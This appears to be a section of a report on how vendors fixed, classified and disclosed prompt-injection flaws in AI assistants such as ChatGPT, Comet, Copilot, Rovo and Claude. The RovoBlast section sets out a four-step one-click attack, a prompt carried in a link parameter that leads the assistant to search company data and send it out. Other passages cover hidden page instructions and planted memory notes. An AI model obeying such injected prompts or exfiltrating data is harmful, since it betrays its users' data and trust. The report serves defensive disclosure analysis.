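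Anthropic fixed PromptFiction in its app before Oasis Security published its findings, which protected users who had updated. In Security Buzz's *PromptFiction Turns Claude Feature Into Attack Vector*, Randolph Barr of the security company Cequence says that Anthropic moved quickly, but acknowledges that the timeline is not public. Without knowing when the vulnerability was reported, outsiders can't tell whether the fix took a week or several months.

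Perplexity released a first fix for Comet two days after Brave's report on hidden instructions in web pages, but it dismissed the report on CometJacking that LayerX sent a month later. A heading in a Valasys Media article refers to a patch for CometJacking, but LayerX's report does not mention one.

### Fixes on the vendor's servers

Most of the software behind a consumer assistant runs on the vendor's servers. A *server-side fix* changes that software and can protect everyone within hours, without users having to install anything. A fix to a desktop app spreads more slowly. Claude Desktop users were safe from PromptFiction only once they had the repaired version, and Oasis Security advised them to check that they had it.

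When a vendor releases a new numbered version of an app, researchers can also compare it with the old one to see what changed. They can't do this with ChatGPT's servers, so when an attack stops working, they may not know whether the vendor removed the cause, trained a filter to recognise the researcher's wording, or changed the model for an unrelated reason. When Rehberger's memory attack on ChatGPT stopped working in July 2024, rewording it was enough to make it work again.

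Gradual releases add to the uncertainty. A researcher who tested a single account when OpenAI's first link fix had reached only 1% of users would almost certainly have tested the old version. A vendor can also give two accounts different models or page designs on the same day, so a failed attack on one does not show that the other is safe.

Brave's tests of Perplexity's Comet show that a single check of a fix can be unreliable. According to Swipe Insight, Brave found Perplexity's first fix incomplete on 28 July 2025. The flaw appeared fixed on 13 August, but further tests after Brave published on 20 August showed that the protection was still incomplete, and Brave reported it again. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* says that Perplexity released a more complete fix on 28 July. That second fix may have had a gap from the start, or a later change may have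 weakened it.

A server-side fix can stop working without anyone noticing. A new model may respond to wording that the previous model ignored, or programmers may leave out a check when they rebuild a page. OpenAI had a similar failure when it released new apps without the `url_safe` check that its website already made. Vendors could guard against such lapses by rerunning every reported attack many times before each release. Outsiders can do this only for attacks whose exact wording is public, and researchers often withhold it to protect users.

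Fixing a memory flaw also leaves a problem that ordinary patches do not, because blocking new writes does not remove notes that attackers have already planted. The notes are on the vendor's servers, so the vendor could search for known malicious text and delete it or warn affected users. However, this would require scanning people's private memories and would miss notes that the model had reworded. Varonis does not mention any such clean-up in its account of the CoSnitch patches.

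### Publicity and expected behaviour

Most of the teams that found these attacks work for companies that sell security products, and a named attack with a dramatic description brings those companies press coverage and customers. Varonis introduces CoSnitch as a flaw that takes data "from enterprises", but it affected only Copilot Personal, not the Microsoft 365 version that companies buy. The description is defensible if employees connect work accounts to the personal product, but it makes the flaw sound broader than it was.

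Vendors that classify a problem as expected behaviour do not have to pay a reward, find engineers to fix it or admit to a vulnerability. Sometimes the classification is right. OpenAI rejects reports that ChatGPT can run code inside its sandbox, because that is what the sandbox is for, and it warns researchers that a model may only be pretending to run code or reveal secrets. Its rules introduce these exclusions with the words "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT.", which suggests that it receives many such reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* counts 409 rewarded vulnerabilities, which triagers had to separate from all the other reports, in almost three years, or about 12 a month.

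Publication can make a vendor reconsider. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic did not tell Rehberger that his file upload finding was in scope until after he had published it. OpenAI released its second link fix three days before Tenable's deadline, but it had been working on the fix for weeks and the timing may be a coincidence. The file upload vulnerability was still open the following July despite the publicity, and TRA-2025-11 was still unfixed when Tenable published it.

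The companies also differ in how much control they seek over publication. OpenAI's security programme requires researchers to get authorisation before they publish. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to wait for written notice. Google pays rewards only if researchers give it time to fix the bug, but it does not try to control what they disclose. It summarises this position as "we buy bugs, not silence" in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A vendor that rejects a report weakens its case for secrecy, because the researcher has little reason to wait for a fix that the vendor does not plan to make.

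Publishing a vulnerability can help users even after the vendor has fixed it. Oasis Security understood that the other researcher who reported PromptFiction did not intend to publish. If Oasis Security had not published either, people running an older version of Claude Desktop might never have learned why they needed to update it.

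## How warnings pass from one vendor to another

A published attack can warn other vendors as well as users. The prompt parameter is a good test of whether this happens, because by August 2026 researchers had published eight attacks that used it or a close equivalent against assistants from five companies.

### The prompt parameter from ChatGPT to Rovo

The last column of the table lists attacks from the first column that were already public when the researchers made their report. This assumes Tenable published its advisory on 14 July 2025, the date it had given OpenAI.

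| Product and attack | Reported to the vendor | Published | Already public by the report date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 (planned) | None |
| Comet (CometJacking) | 27 August 2025 | By 4 October 2025 | ChatGPT |
| Copilot Personal (Reprompt) | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | ChatGPT |
| Atlassian's Rovo (RovoBlast) | 4 November 2025 | July and August 2026 | ChatGPT, Comet |
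| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT, Comet |
| Claude's website (Claudy Day) | Date not published | 18 March 2026 | Unknown |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Date not published | June 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Desktop (PromptFiction) | Date not published | 15 July 2026 | Unknown |

Perplexity could have known about the problem from public sources, since Tenable's advisory had been out for about six weeks when LayerX reported CometJacking. It is unknown whether anyone at Perplexity had read it. Perplexity dismissed even a direct report about its own product, so earlier notice of Tenable's work might not have changed its decision.

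Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August, according to Red Hot Cyber, four days after LayerX reported CometJacking to Perplexity. Varonis cites both Tenable and LayerX in its January article, but only Tenable's advisory could have warned Microsoft before Varonis did. CometJacking was not public in August, and The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) covered it on 4 October.

Microsoft learned of CoSnitch after Reprompt, so it did not need an outside warning about that attack. The same is true of SearchLeak if that report also came after Reprompt. In January, Varonis wrote that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers, but SearchLeak later used the same parameter in that product. Taler writes that the researchers were surprised it worked, given the extra protections that workplace products are supposed to have. Varonis has not published the date of its SearchLeak report,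 so it is unclear how long Microsoft had to check its other products.

In February 2026, Microsoft warned about links to five companies' assistants, calling them a practical one-click route for attackers. Microsoft had evidently not closed every such route in its own products by then, because the one used in CoSnitch was still open.

The main lesson from ChatGPT, not to run a linked prompt automatically, would have prevented one of Anthropic's two cases, PromptFiction, but not the other, Claudy Day, which depended on hidden text. Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* (2026) covered PromptFiction a year after Tenable's planned publication date. Outsiders don't know when a researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic, so they cannot tell how much of that year the company had before then.

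### RovoBlast

Rovo is an assistant for companies that use Atlassian's products, such as Jira for tracking work and Confluence for shared documents. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that works in four steps:

1. The victim clicks a link with a prompt in a parameter called `rovoChatPrompt`. The link normally includes the organisation's ID, but the attacker can leave this blank and Atlassian will open the victim's default organisation.
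2. Rovo runs the prompt with the victim's access. It displays no warning and does not mark the chat as having started from a link.
3. Rovo searches the company's data. When Varonis asked what it could read, it listed Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and databases as well as Atlassian's own products.
4. A built-in tool called ResearchAgent, which can visit a series of websites without further approval, sends the results to the attacker.

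The researchers used this method to take Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that contained personal data, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. Varonis says one click was "usually enough" but gives no count. Unlike in Reprompt, the researchers did not have to make the assistant repeat its requests to get past a filter.

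Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that Varonis had identified the same technique in Copilot in January, but that is when the Copilot flaw, Reprompt, became public. Bugcrowd's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026) shows that Atlassian received the RovoBlast report on 4 November 2025, more than two months earlier. Atlassian could have read about the ChatGPT and Comet cases by then, but not about Reprompt. Varonis had already reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft, so the same team took the technique to a second vendor before publishing anything.

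By the time Varonis published Reprompt, with its advice to all vendors, Atlassian already had a specific report of a similar flaw in Rovo. It had accepted the report on 6 January, given it the second-highest priority and paid $6,000. It released the fix on 8 July, 246 days after the report. Customers who read about Reprompt in January had no way to know about the Rovo flaw, which stayed open for almost six more months.

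A warning tied to the details of one product can fail to cover a similar attack on another. Microsoft's published search queries look for parameters called `q` and `prompt` on a list of AI companies' domains, so they would not have found the `rovoChatPrompt` parameter on an Atlassian address.

Atlassian told SecurityWeek that this class of attack affects AI systems across the industry. It compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. That advice offers little protection here, because the link leads to Atlassian's own site.

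### Telling several vendors at once

In *multi-party coordinated disclosure*, a researcher privately tells every affected vendor about a flaw, and they agree on a publication date. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can contact the vendors for the researcher and normally publishes after 45 days. In an older version of its disclosure policy, Atlassian offered to help researchers publish through CERT/CC.

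In their published accounts, Tenable, LayerX, Varonis and Oasis Security each describe reporting to the company whose product they had attacked. None of them mentions CERT/CC or a joint notice, though they may have had other contacts that they did not publish. In January, Varonis said it was working with other AI vendors on further vulnerabilities, without naming them.

Researchers can also notify competing companies of a shared weakness themselves, before publishing it. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found HashJack, which is a different attack from a prompt link. It hides instructions in the part of a web address after the # sign. Cato told Perplexity in July and Google and Microsoft in August, according to a press report quoted in Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*.

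Vendors can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats specific to advanced AI. None of the published accounts of prompt-link attacks mentions the Forum, but its exchanges are confidential, so members may still have shared their findings. Perplexity and Atlassian were not members when the Forum announced the agreement, so they could not have relied on it for a warning.

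National response teams passed on some of the findings, but only after publication. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025) appeared on 6 October, two days after the report in The Hacker News. Such alerts can reach users who do not follow security research, but they do not give other vendors advance warning.

### CVE records for hosted assistants

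If OpenAI had obtained a CVE for its prompt links in July 2025, the record would have named only ChatGPT. Companies that use ChatGPT and check new CVEs against a list of their software would have received an alert. Microsoft and Atlassian would have found no match in their own products, because Copilot and Rovo do not contain ChatGPT's code. Someone would have had to read the description and think to test a similar feature.

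A warning must describe a flaw well enough for another vendor to know what to test. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the record for SearchLeak, does not. It states only that special elements in a command allow an attacker to disclose information, and it doesn't mention the link or Bing. It classifies the flaw as CWE-77, the general category for command injection, although the same catalogue has a narrower category, CWE-1427, for input to language models.

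The record also caused some confusion about severity. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the "critical" rating to Varonis and the medium score of 6.5 to Microsoft. Both appear in Microsoft's own record, which uses a separate scale for each. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 7.5 because it assumed the victim did not have to do anything.

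CVE-2026-24301 is very probably the record for CoSnitch, although Microsoft does not use that name or mention the parameter. Microsoft published the record on 18 August, the same day as Varonis's article, and it lists the product as "Copilot Web" and credits Lior Adar of Varonis. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* also links to the record. Two other people are credited, one of them a Microsoft employee, so others may have found the flaw independently.

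CoSnitch consisted of three flaws, and it is unclear how many of them the record covers. The record's title refers only to information disclosure. Its score of 8.8 includes a high impact on data integrity, which would fit the memory write, but the record does not describe a memory write.

The CVE gave other vendors no early warning either. Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 21 January 2026, almost seven months before it published any details.

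Companies differ in when they issue CVEs for software that runs on their own servers:

| Product | Where the fix went | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompt links | OpenAI's servers | Tenable's own number, TRA-2025-22; no CVE in its advisory |
| Reprompt | Microsoft's service | No CVE at publication |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft's servers | CVE-2026-42824 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft's servers | Very probably CVE-2026-24301 |
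| RovoBlast | Atlassian's servers | A public Bugcrowd report; no CVE in Varonis's article |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | Several CVEs |
| PromptFiction | The user's computer | No CVE in Oasis Security's report |

Microsoft's records for SearchLeak and CoSnitch state that customers have nothing to install and that the purpose of the CVE is transparency. The CVE system has a tag for such cases, "exclusively-hosted-service", which appears on GCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a copy of another Copilot record. But iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reports that Reprompt had no CVE, so Microsoft has not assigned CVEs consistently.

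Atlassian's *Security Advisory Publishing Policy* promises advisories for critical flaws in self-managed products, which customers run themselves. Rovo is a hosted service, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that customers had no patch to apply for RovoBlast. That removes one reason for an advisory, but customers may still want to check whether anyone used the flaw before July.

Claude Code, Anthropic's installed programming tool, gets CVEs, including for leaks caused by injected text. An entry from GitLab (2025) describes how untrusted content could make Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Claude Desktop is also installed software with numbered versions, so where the program runs cannot explain why Oasis Security's report includes no CVE.

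### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE ATLAS is better suited to a shared design problem because it catalogues attack methods without tying them to a product. Its entry AML.T0080 covers poisoning an AI agent's context, with a subentry for memory. To classify planted recommendations, Microsoft needed that entry as well as AML.T0051 for the prompt injection and an ATT&CK entry for malicious links. ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks.

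Developers can use these ATLAS entries to plan tests, and researchers can use them to find related work that uses different names. But a vendor can't learn from ATLAS that its own product is vulnerable. AML.T0080 describes what happens to the memory, so a developer who reads it might not think to check whether a link runs a prompt.

The non-profit OWASP publishes lists of common security risks for software developers. Oasis Security points out that prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models, so a vendor could not reasonably claim that the general risk was unknown. But the category is broad, covering everything from a poisoned web page to a prompt link. OWASP's separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes memory and context poisoning.

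### What EU law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

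The law covers software that people install, such as Claude Desktop or the Comet browser. It also covers processing on the manufacturer's servers if the manufacturer is responsible for the server software and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The law may therefore cover the servers behind an assistant's app. It generally does not cover an assistant that people use only through a website, because that is an online service. Most major assistants have both an app and a website, and it is not yet clear how regulators will treat a flaw that affects only the website.

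The reporting duty would probably not have applied to these attacks, even in products it covers. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and a researcher's demonstration does not count. Microsoft's records list both SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to planted recommendations, because real companies have tried to write to users' memories. A regulator would still have to decide that those companies are malicious actors and that saving a requested preference is a vulnerability.

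EU data protection law does cover hosted assistants. A company must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty also applies only when a breach has actually occurred. Neither law requires OpenAI to tell Microsoft or Atlassian about a flaw in ChatGPT that their products might share.

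### Whether to notify every vendor before publication

When a flaw is published, attackers as well as vendors learn which feature to try next. Attackers need very little further information to try prompt links, because anyone can put a harmless question in a link and see whether it runs. A vendor can run the same test in minutes. A short private notice to the main assistant companies in mid-2025 would have let each of them check its website, desktop app and workplace products before Tenable published.

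Each additional recipient of such a notice makes a leak more likely. In January 2018, companies preparing fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two vulnerabilities in widely used processors, had to disclose the flaws six days early after outsiders worked out much of the problem from public clues.

Waiting for every vendor to finish its fix could also take a long time. If Tenable had waited for Microsoft to fix CoSnitch, it would have published 13 months later than planned. During those months, ChatGPT's users would have had no explanation of a flaw that OpenAI had already fixed, and other researchers would have had less reason to test similar products.

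Deciding whom to tell is also hard. Microsoft's list of five assistants would be a sensible start, but it does not include Rovo, and many ordinary business products now have a chat box that a link might fill. A researcher would have to test each product or send unverified guesses. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's bug bounty may also stop researchers from describing a flaw to a competitor, although they could test the competitor's product separately.

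A fixed publication date would avoid the longest delays. The researcher could send the known vendors a general description a few weeks before that date, then publish on schedule even if some had not responded. This suits prompt links, because vendors can test for the flaw using only the general description. It would help less with SearchLeak's route through Bing, which depended on details of Microsoft's services. It also would not help with a vendor that dismisses the report, as Perplexity did.
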